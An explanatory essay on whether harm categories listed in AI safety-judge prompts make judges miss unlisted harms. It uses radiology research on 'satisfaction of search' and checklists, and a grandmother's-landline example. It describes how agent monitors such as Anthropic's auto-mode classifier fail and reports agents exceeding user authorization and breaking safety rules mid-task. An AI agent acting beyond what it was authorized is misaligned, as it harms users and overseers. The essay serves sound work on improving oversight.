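# Do lists of harms make AI safety judges miss the harms that are not listed?

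## What happens when a safety judge is given a list of harms?

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write, for example by running commands, sending emails, moving money or filling in forms on a user's behalf, often over many steps. Some of those steps can do damage, so developers add a check before the agent carries out an action. The check is often a second language model, or the same model with a different prompt. A safety judge is a language model prompted to decide whether a text, a response or an agent's action is harmful. A self-check is when an agent makes that decision about its own planned action.

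Judge prompts usually list the kinds of harm to look for. A judge given five kinds of harm may look only for those and miss a sixth that it would have noticed without the list. It may also stop looking once it finds one harm, an error radiologists call "satisfaction of search."

Judges of this sort are in everyday use, including in Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the agent's riskier actions before they run, replacing human approval. In practice, users clicked "approve" 93% of the time. Auto mode is now the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

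### From a prediction to a verdict

Some agents use a world model to predict an action's outcome before taking it. The world model, often itself a language model, takes the current situation and a candidate action and describes what would follow. In one common arrangement, which the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) calls "world model as verifier", the agent proposes an action, the world model predicts the consequences, and the system then executes the action, replaces it or sends it back for revision.

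*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind for agents that operate a computer. Its world model receives the state of the screen, the candidate action, the task, the recent steps, the current plan and a set of written safety policies. It predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, then lists any policies the predicted outcome would violate. A fixed rule converts the violations into a risk score, and the action goes ahead if the score is at or below a threshold. If no candidate passes, the agent gets an explanation and tries again.

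Chen and colleagues stress that predicting a state is different from predicting a risk, which also requires a judgment about which outcomes are bad. Their design uses policies to make that judgment. Because the score depends only on violated policies, an outcome can be predicted accurately and still add nothing to the score. One general policy, that every action must serve the user's goal, catches some unforeseen problems, but only those that interfere with the task.

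Suppose a family asks an agent to cut its household bills. The agent finds a landline that is rarely used for outgoing calls, plans to cancel it, and correctly predicts a saving of £20 a month. But the call records also show one incoming call every morning, and the family calendar shows that this is the housebound grandmother's daily call. The judge's prompt lists security, privacy, financial loss, injury and illegality. Losing the call is an unlisted harm because it falls under none of these categories. A policy about serving the user's goal would not stop the plan either, because cancelling the line does lower the bills. In a second version of the plan, the agent also emails the account password to the phone company in plain text, which is a listed harm under security.

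Even a good verdict helps only if the system acts on it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with no predictions, agents that received predictions as advice, and agents whose actions had to pass a gate based on the predictions. On a benchmark of digital office work, Qwen3.5-27B's score for following the safety rules was 76.8 out of 100 with no predictions, 73.4 with advice and 85.1 with the gate. The gate raised this score for all four models on that benchmark, but its effect on simulated household tasks was mixed. Zhao and colleagues also gave agents predictions verified in a sandbox, but the agents still violated safety rules later in the task.

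### Inside the judge prompt

A typical judge prompt has four parts, which Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, set out when they released an early safety judge from Meta:

- the guidelines, which are numbered categories of violation with a description of what each one covers;
- an instruction about whose messages to judge, the user's or the model's;
- the conversation itself;
- the output format, which is "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the violated categories on the second.

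For a judge of planned actions, the plan and its predicted outcome take the place of the conversation.

Llama Guard's own list had six categories: sexual content, violence and hate, suicide and self-harm, controlled substances, illegal weapons, and criminal planning. The guard prompt in *DARWIN* (2026) has nearly the same layout but nine categories, including copyright violation and politically sensitive topics. These lists cover what people and chatbots write, but lists for agents also have to cover the consequences of what agents do. *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 569 records of agents at work, used nine categories: financial loss, data loss, property damage, privacy leakage, computer security, physical health, illegal activities, bias and offensiveness, and ethics and morality.

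Small differences in wording can change which harms count as listed. For tests with Llama Guard, Yuan and colleagues used a slightly different set of nine, in which "physical health" became "physical and mental health". The grandmother's loss plausibly fits that entry, but it is missing from the other list unless the judge stretches "ethics and morality" to cover it. *AgentDoG2* (2026) includes psychological and emotional harm among its 11 categories of real-world harm, but the definition requires documented distress and credible evidence of its impact. That suits a reviewer reading a record of past events, but a judge looking at a plan has no distress to document yet, so the lost call could fail to meet the definition.

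Developers still have good reasons to write lists. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a judge that takes a written policy along with the content to classify. The developer decides what the policy forbids, can read the model's reasoning to see how it reached a verdict, and can revise the policy without retraining the model. Lists can also make enforcement more consistent. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) warns that teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, which can lead to gaps in protection, uneven enforcement or filtering that is too broad. Named categories also let auditors count the cases in each one.

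Nobody who writes these lists seems to think they are complete. OpenAI calls its six policies for teenagers a starting point and urges developers to extend them, and Inan and colleagues include a similar disclaimer with Llama Guard's six categories. But the judge usually gets the list without the disclaimer.

For the phone-line plan, four versions of the prompt might read as follows.

| Version | Instruction to the judge |
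|---|---|
| Closed list | "Does this plan involve a harm to security or privacy, a financial loss, an injury or an illegal act? Answer safe or unsafe and name the category." |
| List with a catch-all option | The same, with "other harm" as a sixth category. |
| Open-ended | "Is this plan harmful in any way? Explain." |
| List followed by an open question | The closed-list question, and then: "Leaving the list aside, could this plan hurt anyone in some other way?" |

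A closed list, such as the one in the *DARWIN* prompt, names the categories to consider and offers no others. Some real judges use lists with a catch-all option. *JurEE not Judges* (Nasrabadi, 2024) compares several category lists. Among them, the list for Nvidia's AEGIS ends with "Other" and "Needs caution", while those for Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderation service and Google's Perspective have no such entry. The open-ended prompt in *LCO* (2026) contains the task, the steps so far and the upcoming action, followed by the question "Is this action safe to execute?"

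The main prompt in *R-Judge* is also open-ended. It is worded as a self-check, telling the model to analyze whether "your actions as an agent are safe", though the records are of finished actions. The variant with nine risk types is harder to classify. It tells the model to "especially focus on" risk types "including" the nine, which allows other types but doesn't ask for them. It omits the benchmark's tenth type, "miscellaneous", which accounts for 73 of the 569 records. Yuan and colleagues compared the two wordings and found that the effect differed from model to model.

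### Four ways to miss the grandmother's call

Suppose the judge reads the plan and doesn't mention the grandmother in its answer. Before blaming the list, we have to check that the judge could have known about her. Anthropic's classifier, for example, sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not what the commands return, because the results could contain hidden hostile instructions, so it would never see the call records. Even if the judge does see the records and the calendar, there are at least four possible explanations for the omission.

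One possible effect is narrowing, also known as checklist anchoring, in which the list makes the judge less likely to notice harms outside it. The judge checks the plan for harms involving security, privacy, money, injury and law, finds none, and doesn't mention the morning call. A test is to give the same judge the same plan with and without the list. If it mentions the call only when the list is absent, the list has affected which harms it mentions.

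The list may not have changed what the judge notices, though. Under scope restriction, the judge leaves a harm out of its verdict because the instructions exclude it, whether or not the judge noticed it. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to do this. They took examples of unsafe text, removed the violated categories from the prompt, and changed the correct answer to "safe". They wanted a judge that would apply only the list a developer supplied. If such a judge labels the phone-line plan safe, it has worked as intended, and whoever wrote the list is at fault.

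Narrowing and scope restriction produce the same verdicts, so telling them apart requires evidence of what the judge noticed. The judge's written reasoning, if any, may help. A better prompt would let the judge report unlisted harms separately from its verdict. Asking it afterwards whether it saw anything else gives weaker evidence, because the question can prompt it to search again. Deployed judges do sometimes notice a harm and let it through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The mistake there was about consent rather than scope, but a count of verdicts would not have revealed that reason either.

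Satisfaction of search needs the second version of the plan, the one with the emailed password. The judge finds the password, answers "unsafe: security", and looks no further. This counts as satisfaction of search only if the judge would have reported the lost call had there been no password to find. So the test keeps the prompt fixed and takes the password out of the plan. (With a closed list the judge might never report the call in either version, in which case the password is not to blame.)

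The plan gets blocked either way, so whether the failure matters depends on what happens next. The agent removes the password and resubmits the plan. If the system judges the revised plan afresh, as the gates in *SafePred* and in Zhao and colleagues' experiments do, a judge affected only by satisfaction of search should now catch the lost call. A judge affected by narrowing would miss it again, because the list is still there. If a person instead fixes the email and lets the rest of the plan run, nothing catches the lost call.

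An output format can produce the same pattern even when the model finds every harm. The labelling prompt in *AgentDoG* (2026), which sorts agent records already marked unsafe, allows exactly one category of real-world harm per record, so a model that noticed both the password and the grandmother would have to leave one out.

The last explanation is a stricter decision threshold, meaning that the judge needs more evidence before it reports a harm. It considers the morning call but decides that the case is too weak to report, because perhaps the family could ring a mobile instead, or she may have other visitors. A list could have this effect if its definitions require proof, as the entry on psychological harm in *AgentDoG2* does, or if a set of named violations makes the judge more reluctant to accuse. If only the threshold changed, the judge would flag fewer harmful plans and also fewer harmless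 ones.

### Sensitivity and threshold in numbers

That last symptom is measurable. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and statistics, separates an observer's sensitivity, which is how well it tells harmful cases from harmless ones, from its threshold. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of harmful cases that the judge flags, and F is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The formula assumes that the judge's impression of harm follows bell curves of equal width for harmful and harmless cases. That is rarely exactly true, but it is close enough for a first comparison.

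Here are three invented judges:

| Judge | Harmful plans flagged | Harmless plans flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 |
| B | 60% | 8% | 0.25 + 1.41 = 1.66 |
| C | 60% | 20% | 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09 |

Judge B misses twice as many harmful plans as judge A, yet the two have almost the same d′, about 1.7. B tells harmful plans from harmless ones about as well as A but needs more evidence before it flags one. An instruction to be more cautious might be enough to make it behave like A. Judge C misses as many harmful plans as B but raises as many false alarms as A, so it is less sensitive than either. An experiment that reports only that a list cut detection from 80% to 60% therefore doesn't show whether the list made the judge require more evidence, like B, or made it less sensitive, like C.

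Anthropic's classifier allows a real comparison because its two stages use the same block rules and differ only in the final instruction. The first stage is told to "err on the side of blocking" and answer immediately. It missed 6.6% of a set of real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second stage re-examines the flagged actions with written reasoning. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%.

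Putting those rates into the formula gives a d′ of about 2.9 for the first stage and 3.6 for the pipeline. The pipeline separates dangerous from ordinary actions better than its first stage does, but it misses more than twice as many dangerous ones because its threshold is much stricter. These values are rough, since the set of overeager actions had only 52 items. Still, the miss rate rose by ten percentage points while the list of rules stayed the same. If an experiment changes both a list and the tone of its instructions, an effect of the tone could easily be mistaken for an effect of the list.

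A d′ for all harms pooled together can also hide the effect. A list might make a judge better at detecting harms that involve passwords and worse at detecting harms that involve grandmothers, and if most of the test cases involve passwords, the overall figure will go up. Listed and unlisted harms need separate hit rates, but many benchmarks make that difficult because the list and the test cases come from the same place. Chen and colleagues drew the policies for each of their two benchmarks from the paper that introduced it. Their agents complied with policy in 99% of tasks on one and 97.6% on the other, which are strong results for harms that were already listed.

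## What do radiologists miss after a first finding, and does a checklist help?

In the 1960s, researchers who studied errors in reading X-rays proposed that a radiologist who finds one abnormality feels that the image now makes sense and stops looking. The name "satisfaction of search" comes from this idea. Nobody tested it in an experiment for almost thirty years, according to a review by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*. The review cites an estimate that missed second findings account for up to a third of some kinds of reading error.

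### The same X-ray with and without a nodule

When a radiologist reports one abnormality on an ordinary X-ray and misses another, the first finding may not be the cause, because the missed abnormality may simply have been harder to see. To test for this, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990), in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, measured how accurately readers detected the real, or "native", abnormalities in a set of chest radiographs with and without a simulated nodule, a small round spot of the sort that can turn out to be cancer. The nodule never overlapped the native abnormality, which was physically identical in both versions, and the researchers counted only what readers reported about the native abnormality. If readers detected it less accurately when the nodule was present, the nodule had to be the reason.

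The researchers measured accuracy with receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves. A reader rates how confident she is that an image shows an abnormality. For each level of confidence, the researchers calculate the share of real abnormalities she would catch and the share of normal images she would wrongly flag if she reported everything at or above that level. Plotting the first share against the second gives the curve. The area under it is 0.5 for a reader who guesses and 1 for a perfect reader, and it measures how well she tells abnormal images from normal ones, whatever threshold she uses for reporting.

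Adding the nodules lowered both the average area under the curve (p = .025) and a second accuracy measure related to d′ (p = .017). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the nodules had no effect. The evidence was weaker when Berbaum and colleagues pooled all the readers' responses into a single curve (p = .080 for the area and .047 for the other measure).

It is hard to tell from those figures how often readers miss a second finding. Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*. They generated artificial breast images in which each image with two lesions had matching versions with one lesion removed. Thirty-four people with experience of breast imaging and 42 novices searched the images. On average, they found 52.2% of lesions that were alone in the image, but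 only 29.6% of second lesions in images with two. Experience made no difference to the size of the drop.

That is a big effect, but the design may have enlarged it. The participants knew that no image contained more than two lesions, and they clicked on healthy tissue in about half of the single-lesion images. Someone who had clicked on one real lesion and a patch of healthy tissue might reasonably have thought there was nothing left to find.

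The effect doesn't depend on medical training or images. Psychologists have reproduced it with students looking for the letter T among shapes like the letter L. They call the effect "subsequent search misses" because the older name implies a cause.

### Four explanations

The review by Adamo and colleagues describes three theories of why people miss things after a first finding. Later radiology experiments suggest another possible cause, a change in the decision threshold.

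| Explanation | After the first finding, the reader ... | An experiment should then find ... |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | ends the search too soon | less time spent searching |
| Used-up attention or memory | still has part of her attention or working memory on the first finding | that she looks at the second abnormality without recognising it, and does better if the first one disappears |
| Search image | looks for more things like the first finding | that she misses dissimilar targets more often than similar ones |
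| Threshold shift | wants more evidence before reporting anything else | fewer correct reports and fewer false alarms, with sensitivity unchanged |

More than one of these explanations can be true. The threshold shift differs from the others because it describes how the reports change without explaining why.

### Fewer findings and fewer false alarms

*Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015) repeated the nodule experiment two decades after the first studies, using computed radiography instead of film. Twenty radiologists read 64 chest images twice, once with an added nodule and once without. Half the images contained some other abnormality. This time the nodule had no detectable effect on accuracy (P = .93), but it made readers less willing to report the other abnormalities (P < .001).

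The nodule had made their threshold stricter, like that of the invented judge B.

Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2017) measured the shift in *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography*. Twenty radiologists near the end of a working day read 64 images under the same two conditions. Adding the nodule lowered the typical rate of correct reports from 0.39 to 0.33 and the typical rate of false alarms from 0.10 to 0.05. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.0 without the nodule and 1.2 with it, so there is no sign of lost sensitivity, and the readers missed more because they were reporting less. The d′ calculation is rough because each rate is the middle of a range of thresholds.

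Apparently the effect changed between 1990 and 2015, and the earlier researchers had also overlooked part of it. When Berbaum and colleagues reanalysed the early data with modern methods, they found a threshold shift there too (P < .01), alongside the loss of accuracy they already knew about (P < .01). The reluctance had been present all along, and only the loss of accuracy went away. They don't know why, but they suspect changes in how radiologists train and work.

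### Did the readers stop too soon?

You would also expect fewer correct reports and fewer false alarms from someone who stopped searching early. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991), in *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*, timed ten observers as they read radiographs. In a typical inspection of 46 seconds, the observers found the nodule at 18 seconds and the native abnormality at 25, and made their false reports at 33. Ending such an inspection early would remove false alarms first, along with some real findings.

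However, the observers did not stop searching early. They spent the same total time on images with one abnormality, two or none, and adding a nodule did not change how long they took to find the native abnormality. Berbaum and colleagues also found no difference in inspection time in the 2015 experiment (P = .58).

Eye tracking gives more direct evidence. For *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (1998), Berbaum, Franken and colleagues recorded how long 20 radiologists looked at the region around each native abnormality. They used only ten radiographs, nine of which had a native abnormality. When readers missed the abnormality, they had looked at it for an average of 7.80 seconds if a nodule was present and 7.45 seconds if there was none. In a second comparison, readers had looked for 9.4 seconds at abnormalities they missed when a nodule was present, and for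 9.5 seconds at abnormalities they detected without a nodule, before reporting them. Readers had therefore looked at the place where the abnormality was even when they missed it.

Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, wrote that Berbaum's work had disproved the idea that radiologists miss further findings because they stop searching too soon after the first, though he added that giving up too quickly seemed to contribute in some cases.

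In *Mechanism of Satisfaction of Search* (1995), Samuel, Kundel and colleagues had eight radiologists read chest images that contained nodules and native abnormalities. The native abnormalities made readers miss nodules, but the nodules didn't make them miss native abnormalities. The researchers concluded that obvious abnormalities draw attention away from subtle ones. Readers also spent less time on images with more than one abnormality, as we would expect if they stopped searching early. But each image had a 30-second limit, and Adamo and colleagues point out that readers ran out of time on more than 80% of trials, which makes the timings hard to interpret.

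Another exception comes from computed tomography (CT), in which the reader scrolls through a stack of slices. Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues (2013), in *Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography*, tested 32 residents and fellows in two experiments. When nodules were added, the readers missed more of the abnormalities already in the scans but raised fewer false alarms, and the area under the ROC curve did not change. This pattern reflects a shift in their threshold for reporting an abnormality. They also spent less time on the slices that contained no abnormality.

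That experiment showed a weakness in the older timings. Readers spent about nine seconds longer on the slices with the nodule and about twelve seconds less on the rest, so their total time hardly changed. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, argue that total inspection time is the wrong measure because it includes the time a reader spends examining and reporting the first finding. Two inspections can last equally long even though one involves less searching. This objection may well apply to the 2015 finding that inspection time was unchanged, but it doesn't apply to the gaze study, where readers looked directly at what they missed.

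Hollingworth and colleagues designed a task to separate searching from reporting. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of dense forest, some fairly easy to spot and some well camouflaged. Each scene came in three versions, with the easy face, the hard face or both. Sixty people without radiological training had 30 minutes to search 60 scenes. They clicked on each face they found and ended the trial when they thought they had found them all.

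Participants found 58.3% of the hard faces when these were alone in a scene and 48.1% of the same faces when an easy one was also present. Participants who missed a hard face gave up after 16.5 seconds of searching if they had found nothing, and after 12.8 seconds, excluding time spent reporting, if they had found the easy face. Those who searched longer after a first find tended to find more of the hard faces (r = 0.54) and to show a smaller drop in detection when an easy face was present (r = −0.32).

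Experiments like this one have a statistical trap, and avoiding it takes a small calculation. Suppose we look only at trials in which the person found the easy face first. That leaves out the trials in which the hard face happened to stand out and the person found it first, so the remaining hard faces are harder than average. The hit rate would fall even if one find had no influence on the next. Let h be the hit rate for hard faces that are alone, and s the share of double finds in which the easy face came first. If the two finds were independent, the expected hit rate for hard faces after an easy one would be

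expected rate = hs / (hs + 1 − h)

With h at 0.583 and s at about 0.88, the formula gives roughly 0.55. Hollingworth and colleagues calculated 55.4% from the individual participants' data and observed 46.2%, so a real effect remained after the correction. (Berbaum's nodule experiments avoid the trap, because they score the native abnormality regardless of which finding came first.)

Eighteen radiologists did a shorter version of the task at a congress in Vienna. They found 68.5% of the hard faces when they appeared alone and 50.0% when an easy face was also present. They too ended trials sooner after a first find (21.2 seconds compared with 31.9), even with reporting time included.

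I don't think this overturns the gaze study. The link between individual search times and misses is a correlation, and Hollingworth and colleagues say that extending the result to radiology will require testing radiologists on radiological images. They have shown that early stopping can be a substantial cause of misses when targets are camouflaged, time is limited and searchers can't be sure that the search is complete. The 1998 chest radiograph study shows that the effect can also occur without early stopping.

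Stopping early was also fairly sensible in the forest. Each participant saw 36 scenes with an easy face, and 12 of those also had a hard one. Of the 24 scenes with no easy face, 12 had a hard one. Someone who had just found an easy face therefore had a one-in-three chance of finding another, while someone who had found nothing had an even chance. Nobody told the participants these odds, but they could have learned them during the task. Other research that Adamo and colleagues review found that people who expect a second target search longer after finding the first. Wolfe compares the behaviour to picking blueberries, where it makes sense to leave a bush once its yield drops below the average for the field. A radiologist who stops searching an image for that reason may miss a tumour.

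### Looking without recognising

If readers look at an abnormality for seven seconds and don't report it, either they failed to recognise it or they recognised it and decided not to report it. Eye-tracking researchers traditionally count a look of less than about half a second as a recognition failure and a longer one as a bad decision. By that rule, the misses in the gaze study were bad decisions.

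In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2000) asked 20 observers to say aloud what they were looking at and what seemed suspicious while they read 58 chest radiographs, with and without an added nodule. If an observer mentioned a suspicious feature but left it out of her report, she had decided against reporting it. If she looked at the region and mentioned nothing, she had probably not recognised the feature. Most of the errors were failures of recognition. A judge's written reasoning might be used in the same way to tell narrowing from scope restriction.

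Failures of recognition fit the theory that the first finding uses up attention or memory. Adamo and colleagues collect the laboratory evidence for this theory, which comes mostly from letter searches. People find more second targets if the first one disappears once they click on it. They miss more second targets when there is clutter around them, although the same clutter doesn't increase misses when there is only one target. They also miss some second targets when their eyes land on them within about 200 to 500 milliseconds of the first, a period when people often fail to notice new targets.

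One of these experiments resembles an agent resubmitting a corrected plan. The researchers ended the search as soon as a participant found the first target, then showed the same display a little later with that target removed. Participants then found the remaining target as often as they found targets that had been alone from the start, so removing the first finding and searching again eliminated the extra misses, at least in people.

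The search-image theory has mixed support. In a simulated baggage check with close to 100 possible targets, people missed fewer second items when these resembled the first, and fewest when the two were identical. Yet they still missed some identical ones, so a search image can't account for the whole effect. In the mammogram study, Adamo and colleagues found a clear difference between novices and experienced readers:

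| | Second lesion of the same kind found | Second lesion of a different kind found |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 36.7% | 18.9% |
| Experienced readers | 29.4% | 29.8% |

Novices who had found one kind of lesion were about half as likely to find a different kind next as another of the same kind. Experienced readers showed no such bias in what they found, although both groups found a second lesion faster if it matched the first. The comparison is better controlled than most, but lesions of the same kind were identical, unlike real ones.

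If someone judging a plan had a search image, finding the emailed password would lead her to look for other security problems and draw her attention away from the grandmother. Experiments on language models are needed to find out whether they do anything similar.

### Checklists for radiologists

In the 2000 study, observers who described their search aloud were largely protected from the effect, which Berbaum and colleagues had not expected. When the researchers considered only reports about things other than the nodules, the nodules did not reduce the area under the observers' ROC curves, though a closer count of individual misses showed a smaller effect. The researchers thought each observer might have made an informal checklist to have something to say, and that the checklist might have made the search more systematic.

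*Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 2006) tested that guess with a formal checklist. Twenty observers used the checklist while they read 57 chest radiographs with and without an added nodule. The researchers compared them with the observers who had described their search aloud while reading the same radiographs. There was again no satisfaction-of-search effect, but the checklist readers were less accurate overall, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.68, against 0.75 for those who had described their search aloud (P < .001).

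That result is weak evidence that the checklist helped. The gap between the two kinds of image can close because readers do better when the nodule is present or because they do worse when it is absent, and the low overall score makes the second explanation hard to dismiss. The experiment also had no group that read the images in the ordinary way. Berbaum and colleagues concluded that using checklists against these errors was "not warranted". They suspected that the checklist interfered with radiologists' existing search routines, whereas talking aloud had let each reader follow their own.

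Another explanation was that the readers had to turn away from the image to use the list. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016), in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*, therefore had 20 radiologists work through a checklist aloud as they read 64 chest images with and without nodules. The nodules still made them markedly reluctant to report other abnormalities (P < .001), as they had in 2015 without a list. The researchers concluded that the spoken checklist did not reduce this reluctance, though they thought it useful for organising a search, particularly for students.

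The checklist's failure makes some sense if the trouble by then was a threshold shift, a change in how sure readers had to be before reporting a finding. A checklist shows readers where to look without setting that threshold.

### Checklists for students

Students may benefit more from a checklist, since they have no routine for it to disrupt. Kok, Abed and Robben (2017), in *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, randomly assigned 40 medical students to read 18 chest radiographs with or without a checklist. Thirteen radiographs had several abnormalities, three had one and two were normal. The students had an hour to read the whole set and type descriptions of what they found.

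| | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormalities found, images with several | 50.1% | 41.9% |
| Abnormalities found, images with one | 27.5% | 25.0% |
| Normal images correctly called normal | 37.5% | 32.5% |

The difference was statistically significant only for radiographs with several abnormalities (p = 0.04), where it amounted to about one extra abnormality for every four radiographs.

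The experiment can't show whether the list worked by keeping students searching after their first find, because it had no matching images with one of the abnormalities removed. The list didn't improve results on images with one abnormality, but this is weak evidence for that explanation, since there were only three such images and students did very badly on them with or without the list. We also don't know whether the students with the list got better at spotting abnormalities or just wrote down more. Kok and colleagues did not record how students used the list, so some may have gone through it only after reaching a diagnosis.

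### Answering for every item

A related problem is that radiologists miss incidental findings, which are abnormalities that matter but were not the reason for the scan, such as a broken rib on a scan for lung cancer. A radiologist can miss one even if it's the only thing wrong with the patient. *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog* (Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe, 2020) studied this with volunteers and pictures of everyday objects. In most of the experiments, each volunteer memorised three particular pictures, such as one flower and two mugs, and three categories, such as animals or hats, then looked for any of these in displays of four to twelve objects. The particular pictures represent the suspected disease, and the categories represent incidental findings.

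In earlier work with the same task, people missed 36.6% of category targets when these were rare, but only 3.6% of targets that were particular pictures. Nartker and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the misses.

| Procedure | Category targets missed |
|---|---|
| Regular reminders, with three categories to remember | 30% |
| Regular reminders, with one category to remember | 26% |
| One question about the particular pictures, then one about the categories | 35% |
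| A yes-or-no answer for each of the six targets | about 18% |

The reminders were extra trials in which a red box marked one object and the volunteer said whether it was a target. Volunteers got about 98% of these right, so they knew their categories. But the reminders did not reduce the number of targets they missed in the ordinary trials, which means forgetting the categories did not cause the misses.

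The two-question procedure failed, although it looks reasonable. Volunteers searched for the particular pictures, then answered a separate question about the categories with the display still in view. They spent a little over two seconds on the first question and about one second on the second. Response times suggest that when they found a category target, they had usually noticed it during the first search, and that otherwise they took only a cursory second look.

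Only the full checklist cut the misses. The six targets stayed on the screen beside the display, and volunteers had to click "yes" or "no" for every one before they could go on. A trial took about 8.5 seconds with the checklist and roughly three with the two questions. Clicking took up some of the extra time, but the drop in misses suggests that volunteers also searched for longer.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the checklist, because the experiments used different volunteers and the checklist experiment had more targets. Category targets appeared in 18% of its trials, compared with 10% in the experiments with reminders or two questions. People miss fewer targets when targets are common. In the earlier work, the miss rate fell from 36.6% to 23% when category targets became as frequent as particular pictures. The checklist group's miss rate was lower still, at 18%, so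 the checklist probably helped, but the comparison overstates how much.

The checklist did not prevent every miss of a second target either. Volunteers missed 1.3% of the particular pictures when one was present and 4.5% when there were two, an increase that Nartker and colleagues think could be satisfaction of search. Finding a particular picture did not make volunteers miss more of the category targets. They missed 18.5% of those that appeared alone and 18.1% of those that appeared with a particular picture.

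A checklist may take too much time for a clinic. A lung or an abdomen can contain a great many incidental findings, and Nartker and colleagues expect that clinicians would rebel if they had to tick a box for each. They mention that some clinicians say they look at the image with no particular question in mind before reading why the patient was sent. This approach would put the open question first instead of last, but Nartker and colleagues had not tested it.

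### What the lists contained

In the experiment by Nartker and colleagues, the checklist included every possible target, so volunteers had no reason to report anything else. The experiment therefore measures how much a checklist helps people find listed targets, but it can't show whether the checklist makes them miss unlisted ones.

Kok and colleagues organized their chest radiograph checklist by anatomical area, which is another way it differs from a list of harms. Its seven areas include the heart and large vessels, the soft tissue and, last, the lungs, with potential pitfalls and commonly missed diagnoses listed beside them. They put the lungs near the end on the advice of Berbaum's 2006 study, which suggests that his checklist was organized by region too. A reader who follows a list of regions checks the whole image, and the list doesn't exclude any kind of abnormality. The equivalent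 for an agent's plan would be a list of the people and records it touches. Anyone who worked through that list would come to the grandmother's morning call, which they might never reach with a list of security, privacy, money, injury and law.

Even so, seven of the 20 students who used the list called it incomplete and said that an incomplete list might mislead the reader. Kok and colleagues suggest, for example, that an entry for rib fractures might make a student forget other rib diseases or fractures of other bones. Their experiment did not test for this. All the students had also attended a 15-minute lecture that covered the same kinds of abnormality as the test, so few of the findings can have surprised them. Even experts can miss what they don't expect. Wolfe recalls an experiment in which only four of 24 radiologists reported an image of a gorilla that he and his colleagues had inserted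 into a chest scan.

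## What happens to the possibilities a checklist leaves out?

Some students who used the checklist from Kok and colleagues worried that an incomplete list could mislead its reader. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) tested almost exactly that in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, giving medical students a list of possible diagnoses that left out the right one in half the cases. Among experiments on people, this is probably the closest match to a safety judge whose list lacks the harm it is judging.

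### A list without the right diagnosis

In Berlin, 90 fourth-year students each diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. Each case opened with a 30-second video, and the same actor played all the patients. Students could then order any of 30 tests, such as a pulse reading or a chest X-ray, and had to interpret the results themselves. Finally, they typed in a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it from 10 to 100.

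The control group gave only this final diagnosis. A second group also wrote down every diagnosis they considered and ranked them before choosing. A third group did the same, but was given a list of 17 diagnoses to consult. The list came in two versions, each containing the right answers for three of the cases and omitting them for the other three. Every student in the third group therefore diagnosed some cases with the right answer on the list and some without it, and using two versions kept the easy cases from all falling on one side.

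| | Final diagnosis correct | Right diagnosis among those the student wrote down | Average confidence | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 49% | not recorded | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Students' own list only | 53% | 69% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| Ready-made list, right diagnosis missing | 43% | 66% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |
| Ready-made list, right diagnosis included | 75% | 89% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |

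Listing the right diagnosis clearly helped (P < .001). It is much less clear that omitting it did harm, because the difference between 43% and 49% is not statistically significant (P = .602). After adjusting for the difficulty of the cases, Kämmer and colleagues estimated a loss of three percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 9. They had recruited only enough students to detect a large effect, so they could easily have missed a modest one. The students clearly could still find diagnoses that were not on the list, but the data are also consistent with a loss of ten points, which would matter in a safety judge.

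The students who wrote their own lists are a better comparison than the control group, because their instructions were the same as those for students given the incomplete list, except that they had no ready-made list. They wrote down the right diagnosis in 69% of cases, compared with 66% for students with the incomplete list. The two groups also wrote down about the same number of diagnoses (3.7 and 3.9 per case) and ordered about the same number of tests. The diagnoses students wrote down are the experiment's closest measure of what came to mind, and they show no sign that the incomplete list narrowed the possibilities students considered.

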